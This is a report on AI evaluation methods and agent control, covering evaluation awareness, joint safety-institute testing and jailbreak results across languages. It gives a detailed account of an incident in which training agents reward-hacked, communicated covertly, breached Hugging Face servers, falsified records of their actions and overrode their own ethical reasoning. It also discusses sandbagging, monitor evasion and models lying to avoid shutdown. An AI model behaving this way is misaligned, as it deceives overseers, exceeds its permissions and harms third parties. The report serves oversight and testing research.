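Much important work has no answer that software can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI, a research group, gives a reason to expect models to do worse on such tasks. The three measures on which it found that progress had sped up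 mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily.

The trend in time horizons is better established than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If governments wrote a rule that applied once a model passed a 24-hour horizon, a developer whose model was close to that threshold could dispute the result on reasonable statistical grounds.

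### Agents doing real work

Agents are hard to test because their success depends on much more than the model. An early mistake, a different tool or a colleague's half-finished file changes the situation the agent faces later. The UN Panel warns that when several agents interact, they may miscoordinate, come into conflict or collude, and testing one agent at a time will not reveal this. Evaluators can suspect that a test has missed something when results change with the software around the model, or when an agent with good scores does badly at ordinary work.

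Figures from inside OpenAI suggest how large the difference can be. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks unaided. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

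In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. An agent that succeeds at fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour assignments looks much weaker than one with a 27-hour time horizon.

METR explains part of the difference. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and it measures how long they take people who are new to the problem, whereas an employee already knows the project. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the whole result than when software checks it.

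Naam's point is strongest against forecasts that treat a time horizon as a measure of how much of a job AI can do. It is weaker for some dangerous abilities. Breaking into a computer system often has a clear goal and an obvious sign of success, much like METR's tasks, so a long time horizon on such tasks is still a reason for concern.

### Deception and deliberate underperformance

The UN Panel defines deception as an AI system systematically misleading people or other agents about its knowledge, plans or capabilities. Training can encourage this by accident. If a grader rewards a model for reporting that it finished a task but does not check the work, the model learns to report success. The Panel cites cases where models lied and cheated to avoid being shut down.

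A model may also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, either by itself or because a person instructed it to. A developer whose model was close to a capability threshold would have a motive to give that instruction. Evaluators may suspect deliberate underperformance if a model fails easy tasks while completing harder ones of the same type, or if its written reasoning includes a plan to fail. Scores can also be too high. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often exploit loopholes in evaluations, which can earn them a high score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

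Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR checked the model for deliberate underperformance and cheating. It had an AI system review the model's reasoning, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge deliberate underperformance unlikely. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether anything might make the results misleading. This evidence is useful, but part of it relies on OpenAI's word, and the rest depends on the model's reasoning being an accurate record of how it reached its answers.

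### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Tests are often recognisable because benchmark questions tend to be tidier than real requests and staged scenarios may contain implausible details. The clearest sign of evaluation awareness is a model writing in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test, though a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

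*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares what models represent internally with what they write. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers used 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt of each pair that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They built a probe from the average difference in activations between the paired prompts. The probe is a simple formula that scores any prompt as more like a test or more like real use.

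The probe was tested on six open-weight models, using real users' messages and questions from an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, it scored above 0.7 on a measure called AUROC. A score of 0.7 means that, given a random test question and a random real message, the probe ranks the two correctly 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model and had another AI model look for signs that it was aware of being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed none. The probe's reading for a prompt barely predicted whether the answer would mention testing, and for most of the models it predicted this no better than a random direction did.

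In a further experiment, the researchers pushed some models' activations towards the "test" side as the models wrote. These models then mentioned testing more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the internal signal can influence what a model writes.

A score a little above 0.7 still leaves many errors, and benchmark questions differ from users' messages in style and subject, which may explain some of the separation. The study did not measure whether the models behaved better when they detected a test. But the problem may grow with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests, in a regular pattern across several model families.

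Evaluation awareness is already affecting official assessments. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would not have been reliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### What 300 trials without a failure can show

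Suppose evaluators give an agent 300 tasks in which it could leak a user's password, and it never does. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%. The evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. (A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

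A failure rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million uses. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails less than once in a million uses, the evaluators would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

All of this assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Suppose instead that the agent recognises a fraction r of the trials as tests and never leaks a password in those, but fails at a rate q everywhere else, including in all real use. The failure rate in the trials is then (1 − r) × q. The 300 trials put this rate below 1%, but q can be higher. If the agent recognises 90% of the tests, q could be almost 10%, which means nearly 100,000 failures in a million uses. If it recognises every test, q could be anything, and 3 million trials would reveal no more about q than 300 trials do.

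A probe like the one Heidari and colleagues built cannot measure r, because a model can detect a difference without acting on it. Even without any intent to deceive, the bound fails in the same way if the test tasks are easier to handle safely than users' tasks.

### What the responses can establish

Private tests deal well with leaked answers, but a model may still recognise that it is being tested. Outsiders also cannot check the questions for errors, which makes it harder for other countries to rely on the score. Dynamic tests put the model in a working environment and check what it does there, for instance whether a program it writes runs. They can show that a model really has an ability, and evaluators can vary them so that memorised answers are of little use. The UN Panel notes that they cost more to build than a quiz and that few organisations have invested enough in them.

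Testing the whole deployed system can reveal weaknesses that come from its tools, such as the hidden instructions that took over coding agents. The result applies only to the version tested. If the developer connects a new tool or changes the model, someone has to test the system again, and a single time-horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR's list of recent models without a time-horizon estimate has included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3.

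Reading a model's stated reasoning can reveal cheating that doesn't show in the final answer, as it did with GPT-5. A plan to deceive in that reasoning is strong evidence of a problem. Finding nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that a model is safe, because the models that Heidari and colleagues studied carried a signal about testing that they almost never put into words. The Panel therefore insists that the reasoning be faithful and that people be able to read it.

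Interpretability research tries to avoid this problem by examining a model's activations directly. In principle, this could reveal that a model recognises a test even when its output doesn't mention it. Current tools are too imprecise to certify that a model is safe. The probe did worse than chance at several layers of some models, and strong interventions made one model return empty answers. Outsiders also need access to the activations, which developers of closed models do not normally give.

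Monitoring after release is the only one of these responses based on real use, so it avoids the problem of models recognising tests. It also covers far more cases. An agent that fails once in 100,000 uses would almost certainly pass 300 trials, but it would fail about ten times in a million real uses. Developers can look for such failures in anonymised records of use, and users can report them.

But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened and only if somebody notices it, so it may miss a successful deception. The Panel adds that developers have no common standard for analysing usage while protecting privacy, so one company's figures may not be comparable with another's. Monitoring is weakest for open-weight models, because people run them where the developer can't observe their use. Most of the evidence about these models therefore has to come from tests before release, when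 the developer can still withhold a model if the results are bad.

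## Making test results comparable across countries and languages

When two institutes test the same model and get different scores, the model may behave differently in the two settings, or the institutes may have unknowingly run different tests. The international network of AI safety institutes has worked on this problem since 2024, mainly by having members run the same tests and compare their findings.

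### What the institutes must hold constant

- The version of the model and the service that runs it. Some providers store the weights at lower precision to save money, which can weaken a model without changing its name.
- The prompts, including any worked examples and any instruction to reason step by step.
- The settings for randomness and computation. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and a cap on length can cut off an answer before the model finishes.
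- The tools, the software around the model, and whether the safeguards are on.
- The number of attempts and how they count. A model that solves a task in 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 89% of the time. One institute could report 20% and another 89%, and neither would have made a mistake.
- The grading, meaning the criteria and whether people, ordinary software or another AI model apply them.
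- The language, including the quality of the translation and the country whose laws and customs the graders have in mind.

Two institutes checking each other's result on one model should keep all of these the same. Comparing different models is more complicated, because a prompt that works well for one may work badly for another. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore says evaluators should keep the scoring identical in every case but may adapt prompts when the aim is to measure the most a model can do.

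### Four joint exercises

Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave a deliberately easy test of school mathematics problems to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The US institute scored the model at 96.4%, while Singapore's institute scored it at 89.9%. After sharing code and logs, the institutes found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and that their software picked out the final answer in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

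Debugging could not close the gap between countries' scores on a reading test. The US institute had the model reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in the UK. The US score is closer to what a skilled user could get from the model, while the other two are closer to what a casual user would get.

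*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second exercise, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The exercise used over 6,000 newly translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes that knew each language graded the answers.

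On average, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, though always within about 10 to 15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where only about half the answers in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, however, English did worse than several other languages.

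An AI model also graded the answers, and it disagreed with the human graders in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Most often, the AI grader had accepted an answer because it opened with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful information. Grading also depended on national law. Canada's institute graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian standards, under which the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in 2016, so a prompt meant to test for copyright violation no longer asked for anything illegal.

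In the third exercise, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In one type of task, an agent had to post messages from a file in which one message contained a password. The average pass rate was about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. An agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use a tool, as well as by behaving dangerously, so these figures don't show how often the agents behaved dangerously. Translation also caused failures. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could stop working.

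The graders disagreed more than they had over chatbot answers. One AI grader differed from the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The humans also disagreed with each other, such as about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. The instructions told the AI graders to work out whether each task was malicious, even though the institutes already knew. France's institute objected to this and tried a version without that step.

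In a separate part of the exercise, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested which settings affect results by running two models on hacking challenges and changing one setting at a time. Neither rewording the prompt nor removing one of two largely interchangeable tools had a significant effect. A higher temperature lowered one model's performance but did not affect the other's. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. In the first exercise, however, different prompts had changed the reading score by almost ten points, so institutes cannot assume that a setting with no effect on one test will have none on another.

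The most direct check on reproducibility came in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore and South Korea agreed on 12 office tasks, three models, one AI grader and the criteria, and then each built its own testing software. On Singapore's six tasks, the strongest model was both fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's software and 35% in Korea's. Almost all of the gap came from correctness, since the model was fully safe in 100% and 98% of runs, respectively. For the other two models, the share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe differed by less than four percentage points.

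The two institutes agreed on almost everything else, but they disagreed about which model was the most accurate on Korea's six tasks. Singapore left out 17 of its 180 runs because they hit a limit before finishing, while Korea left out none, which may explain part of the difference.

### When a difference is only noise

The numbers in this example are invented. Two institutes each put 200 prompts to a model. The first finds 24 unsafe answers (12%) and the second finds 36 (18%). If the two sets of prompts are independent samples, the 95% margin on the difference is

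1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.18 × 0.82/200) ≈ 0.07

The measured gap is therefore 6 points, give or take about 7. The true gap could be zero or as large as 13 points, so the institutes have not shown that their results differ or that they are the same. Each institute would need about 550 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 6 points.

The institutes can get a more precise comparison from the same 200 prompts by comparing the answers to each prompt. If 20 prompts drew unsafe answers at both institutes, then 4 did so only at the first and 16 only at the second. Prompts with the same result at both no longer add noise, so the margin of error falls to about 4 points and the 6-point gap becomes convincing.

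But a convincing difference between two institutes' results may come from the grading. If the first institute's AI grader misses a third of unsafe answers, a true rate of 18% will appear as 12%, and adding prompts will make that figure more precise without correcting it. To find the cause, the institutes would have to exchange answers and grade each other's.

### Why safeguards weaken in some languages

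Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests largely through examples, many of them in English. The model can apply that training in another language only if it has learned to connect that language's words with the same ideas as their English equivalents. A model trained on little text in a language may understand a harmful request well enough to answer it but not well enough to recognise that it should refuse.

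Weak language skills can also make a model look safer than it is. When testers asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, one model described where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The answer leaked nothing private only because it was nonsense. Vij and colleagues' graders added a "not applicable" category partly for cases like this.

The United Nations Panel reports that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. The joint exercises support this only in part. Japanese and Korean have plenty of text, yet safeguards against jailbreaks were weak in both, and the Cantonese graders found that when a model failed in only one of the two languages, it was as likely to be English as Cantonese. For agents, Seah and colleagues found no consistent pattern across languages. A shortage of training data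 is probably one of several causes, and another may be that developers put less work into safety training outside English.

The Panel's most alarming example is inaccurate machine translation of Tigrinya, which between 7 and 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Translations into or out of the language have turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". The requests were harmless, so better refusals would not prevent these errors, and an evaluation in English would not have revealed them. The Panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use until someone has adapted and tested them for the language and culture concerned.

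Translating an English test is not enough to make its results comparable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that the same output may be low-risk in one country and dangerous in another, depending on local rules, infrastructure and attackers. Vij and colleagues found that models avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where bluntness would seem rude, so a grader that looks for an explicit "no" will undercount refusals in those languages.

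### Who can run the tests

The United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries combined have only 10%. These figures are a rough guide to who can train a frontier model and a poorer guide to who can test one, because testing needs far less computing power. Even so, testing one model at one setting in the third exercise's hacking tests could use almost 3 billion tokens, because there were 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

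Staff are often scarcer. According to the Panel, most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI. Germany decided to create a testing institute only in June 2026. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the government had not yet settled the institute's mandate or what would happen if its researchers found a serious risk. Testing in multiple languages also requires native speakers. A full set in the second exercise had 699 prompts, so the two models produced nearly 1,400 answers to read in each language.

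Access to models is another challenge. The exercises used models that the institutes could download or reach through a public interface, but developers restrict access to some of the most capable models, such as Mythos. The UK's institute has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and many countries became interested in learning from it after it tested Mythos.

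### Capacity first or frontier risks first

Some experts see this inequality as the main technical challenge. They argue that every other part of AI governance relies on measurement, and that tests designed in a few rich countries will miss harms elsewhere. The Panel argues that countries without their own infrastructure or testing capacity risk losing influence over the standards they will later have to use. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues note in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026) that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Voluntary commitments launched at the New Delhi summit include multilingual evaluations, but Bhatia and colleagues warn that these could become a formality without more research and money.

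Those who would put frontier risks first point to how severe the harm could be. An AI-enabled attack on critical infrastructure could hurt countries that had no part in building the model, and some of the damage might be irreversible. Since few companies build frontier models, a few strong institutes could test them all, which would be faster than setting up a laboratory in every country. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) starts from a similar concern and states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of frontier models alone. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI.

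The disagreement is largely about whether a result from a strong institute holds elsewhere. Some results should, such as evidence that a model can find a serious flaw in a widely used operating system. Results about safeguards often will not, because someone who wants dangerous help can ask in whichever language the safeguards are weakest. Frontier testing therefore needs some of the language work that the other side is asking for. When frontier testing and language work compete for the same experts, there is a strong case for testing the most dangerous abilities first, but that doesn't justify treating an English safety result as a global one.

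Part of the capacity gap is not technical, such as a shortage of staff, which money and hiring could fix. Developing a valid safety test for Tigrinya would take research as well as funding.

### What testing standards specify so far

The network's July 2026 document is the closest thing to a shared international method, but it is voluntary. It builds on draft guidance from the US standards agency, NIST, and covers automated tests, in which software or an AI model grades the answers. Evaluators should define in advance what they are measuring, run each question several times and report the uncertainty. They should also keep full logs and record the model version, provider and all settings. Institutes could use these records to trace a discrepancy like the one in the 2024 mathematics test much faster.

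The document also separates the questions evaluators use to improve their prompts from those that produce the final score. Without this separation, evaluators may fit their prompts to the questions they report on and overstate what the model can do. As a starting point, the document suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test.

The document also leaves open the number of trials, and it tells evaluators to check AI graders against human judgement without specifying how much agreement is enough. Two institutes could both follow it and still get results that are hard to compare. It does not cover agents, tests of safeguards, studies of uplift or the interpretation of results, and it has no section on translation. The second, third and fourth exercises were therefore mostly about kinds of testing that the guidance does not yet cover. UK AISI says the network's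 next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

Members also disagree about how much to publish. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists this as unsettled, along with how flexible report templates should be and whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm. Canada's institute has proposed publishing the purpose and method of each test but withholding dangerous data and details of jailbreaks. Other countries could then judge whether a test was sound, but they could not repeat the most sensitive tests.

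Some legal expectations are stricter than the guidance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it. However, the Panel found no comparable evaluation standards across jurisdictions. None of the four exercises included a Chinese institute, so they provide no evidence on whether official tests in China and the network's member countries would give the same model the same score.

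## Keeping AI agents under human control

Test results describe what an agent did during the test, so people still have to direct the agent once it is at work, notice when it goes wrong and be able to stop it. The UN Panel warned in its July report that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

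### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train agents partly by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually stands in for something harder to measure. Developers may want a program that works, for instance, but the software can only check whether the program passes certain tests. If the agent can raise the score without doing the task, training can make it better at that instead, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

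OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions a well-known example from a boat-racing video game. The AI player earned points for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the measurement itself, as the AI player would have done by rewriting the scoreboard.

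In a hypothetical example, a coding agent's honest attempts at a task succeed 20% of the time, while a trick that fools the tests works 90% of the time. At first the agent uses the trick in 1% of its attempts. In a simple form of training, each round makes a strategy more common in proportion to its average score, so the ratio of cheating to honest attempts is multiplied by 4.5 every time (0.9 ÷ 0.2). After four rounds, the agent cheats in about 80% of its attempts.

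Now suppose a monitor catches a fraction d of the cheating and gives those attempts a score of zero. Cheating then earns 0.9 × (1 − d) on average, which is still more than honest work unless d is above about 78%. On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so training favours cheating unless the monitor catches all of it or the developer gives points for reporting that the task is broken. A monitor also makes the kinds of cheating it misses more rewarding relative to the kinds it catches. Press coverage collected in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates Reward Hacking and Obfuscated Cheating in Advanced AI Systems* (2025) reports that in an OpenAI study, AI punished for deception learned to lie better.

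Habits from training can carry over to new situations. OpenAI found that attempts to find hidden files or evaluation code became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the Hugging Face incident. Training then reinforced this behaviour, and the company thinks this may have contributed to the incident. OpenAI analysed its own model after the incident, and the outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose.

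### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The Panel's brief of 21 September draws on disclosures by both companies and on an outside investigation described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read closely, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI could redact the published text, but METR states that it removed nothing else important to the conclusions without noting it.

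The incident is hard to describe without words such as "cheat" and "try". In a note that Tucker and colleagues quote, the Panel explains that it uses these words as shorthand for observable, goal-directed behaviour, not to suggest that agents have humanlike minds.

In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages in an internal software tool not designed for communication. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity later that month, but the leaders who dealt with an outage of the tool in early July did not know about the messages. The security team rebuilt the tool, which happened to erase the messages, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

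The main benchmark was ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into practice software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

On 8 July, agents set up a new message board. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon found a way to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read in the benchmark's paper that a grader would also check how an agent obtained its flag, so they looked for ways to fool the grader.

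About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they were mainly looking for clues about how the grader worked, although early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how agents had obtained their flags, so the attack did not raise their scores.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to cybersecurity tests. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

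METR's findings about how the agents behaved matter more for the question of control than the amount of damage:

- The agents' written reasoning recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in.
- Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which helped the group achieve things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.
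- About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what the agent had done. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed others.

Some agents refused to take part. According to OpenAI, another agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but it continued after a different agent posted "GO" on the board, treating that message as permission.

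Infobae's *El ataque realizado con agentes de IA de OpenAI a Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the Panel called the agents' conduct malicious because they took actions they had identified as unauthorised in their reasoning, then tried to hide them. The Panel argues that the agents' lack of humanlike conscience and moral understanding makes such behaviour harder to predict or correct, and it does not use "malicious" to mean that they were conscious. Infobae also writes that the agents hid their intentions from the people supervising the tests, but this goes further than METR's evidence. In every case where METR saw agents reason about falsifying transcripts, they aimed to fool the automated grader.

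### Three conditions for losing control

In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long considered dangerous in combination: an agent has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment does not prevent it from doing so. All three were present at OpenAI. The misaligned goal was to fool the grader. The agents were capable enough to find previously unknown flaws in real software and to organise hundreds of participants. The environment gave them impossible tasks and a way to communicate, its isolation failed, and OpenAI's monitors were not running on these evaluations.

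The Panel warns that the end of this incident does not show that people will be able to control more capable agents, which may plan better, work longer without supervision, and be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do. The way the attack ended supports this caution. Many of the agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, stopped early on 12 July for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, so its controls had little to do with ending the attack on Hugging Face.

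The incident was still far from a permanent loss of control. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI could identify the model responsible and control access to it. A model that had copied itself to other machines, where nobody could find it or shut it off, would be a much harder problem.

The brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. The panel says that some experts find the most extreme outcomes, such as human extinction, plausible, that others think them highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. A government therefore cannot use the brief to weigh the probability of losing control against the cost of a safeguard. But it can ask which of the three conditions are present when a company wants to deploy an agent, and whether one of them could be removed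 at low cost.

Evidence also suggests that the goals were not unique to this test. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Fortune reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models OpenAI first linked to the attack, had tried to cheat so often in an earlier METR evaluation that METR could not confidently measure its abilities.

### Was it mainly poor cybersecurity?

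Many of the facts support the simpler explanation that OpenAI ran dangerous tests carelessly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The security company Recorded Future considers most of the agents' techniques familiar from attacks by people. Küsters' *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* calls the incident a textbook case of reward hacking but attributes the risk to how freely OpenAI let the model act.

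OpenAI's own figures are the best evidence for this view. The company had software that reads an agent's reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, and found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

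Tucker and colleagues go further, arguing that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do and so did not fail at all. They say the company gave agents a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also warn against treating an agent's written reasoning as a record of its intentions, since a model produces whatever text is plausible given its training and the input.

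Common Dreams reports that the brief lists security lapses in credential handling, isolation, monitoring and response. But the Panel considers the way agents are trained a more serious concern. Current methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it, and safeguards designed today may not work on agents that can understand them and plan around them. Tucker and colleagues favour liability as the remedy, but the Panel says courts would face hard questions about causation, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one company to pay.

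These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI chose to set impossible tasks and to give no reward for stopping, so the misaligned goal was partly the company's doing. In its note on wording, the Panel also attributes the behaviour to corporate choices about training and deployment. Liability would give companies a reason to make better choices and to switch on the monitors they already have, but it would not produce a monitor that can catch an agent whose reasoning looks innocent.

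Better security would probably have prevented most of the harm from today's agents, but that depends on the agents having written down their plans. METR found that they aimed to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, possibly because OpenAI tries not to train models on that reasoning. Whether or not the reasoning reflects real intentions, it predicted the agents' behaviour well enough for a monitor to use. If later training changes that, companies could follow the security practices that would have worked in July and still miss an attack.

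### What a measurable requirement would contain

An assessor cannot test a system against a declaration that AI must remain under human direction, such as the one 22 countries made in September 2026. A measurable requirement would specify the system (including its tools and permissions), what to measure, the acceptable limit, and the test conditions. For example, it could state that an operator must be able to stop the agent, and everything it has started, within 60 seconds at any point in a task.

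Simply requiring a person to approve an agent's actions may achieve little. If an agent asks for approval 600 times in an eight-hour shift, the reviewer has 48 seconds for each request. An assessor can test whether that is enough by planting requests that should be refused and counting how many the reviewer approves.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. The first three concern design and development, the next three testing and deployment, and the last four operation and monitoring. An assessor could turn each into something measurable along these lines:

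| Principle | In plain terms | What an assessor could measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access its task requires | Unneeded permissions, and forbidden actions that succeed |
| Traceable identity | People can find out which agent acted and who runs it | Share of actions that an outsider can trace, and how long it takes |
| Auditability | Records let an investigator reconstruct events | Share of staged events that an investigator reconstructs correctly |
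| Validated deployment | The developer tests the system that people will use | Differences between the tested and released versions |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attempts to manipulate it | Success rate of hidden instructions in files and web pages |
| Multi-agent stability | Agents do not fail in new ways when they interact | How far one bad message spreads through a group |
| Runtime assurance | Automatic checks continue while the agent works | Share of planted violations that monitors catch, and the delay |
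| Interruptibility | People can stop the agent | Time to a full stop, and any activity afterwards |
| Legibility | People can understand what the agent is doing | How often a reviewer correctly predicts its next step |
| Human oversight | People have the time, information and authority to intervene | Share of planted bad requests that reviewers refuse |

The Singapore contributors say that some of these principles have established tools, but practices for groups of agents and for the supply chains behind agents are still being researched. A requirement also has to name who must meet each part, because a developer may control the model, a customer the permissions, and a cloud provider the machines.

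### Testing for least privilege

Suppose a company's agent processes expense claims and has 40 permissions. Logs from 1,000 ordinary claims show that it used only 12. The agent might need some of the other 28 for rare cases, so the assessor removes them one at a time and reruns a set of tasks that includes those cases. If the agent still completes every task without a permission, it doesn't need that permission.

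An agent with few permissions may still be able to get another program with wider access to act on its behalf, so the assessor also needs a team to attack the system using the agent's level of access. The team tries to do things the agent must not do, such as reaching the internet or reading another department's files, and the system fails the assessment if the team succeeds even once.

If the attackers in a test fail to break the isolation, how much that shows depends on their skill. OpenAI had tested its isolation before the incident, and its agents then found flaws that nobody had known about. A sound requirement would therefore set a minimum skill level for the attackers, preferably at least the agent's own, and mandate a new test whenever a more capable model replaces the old one.

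### Testing for interruptibility

The time it takes to stop an agent includes noticing the problem, deciding to act, and shutting the agent down. In July, 11 days passed between the first message on the rebuilt board and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate, so a faster off switch would have made almost no difference.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That is quick for people, but agents on the July message board posted roughly 280 messages and files in an average half-hour.

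To test all three parts, an assessor can plant a harmless violation and measure how long everything the agent started takes to stop. The assessor should repeat the test at random points, including after the agent has passed work to other agents or scheduled it for later, and then look for leftover programs and credentials that still work. Stopping an agent halfway through a payment or a software update can also cause damage, so the assessor should check the state of any systems the agent was using. Passing many of these drills is reassuring only if they resemble real emergencies.

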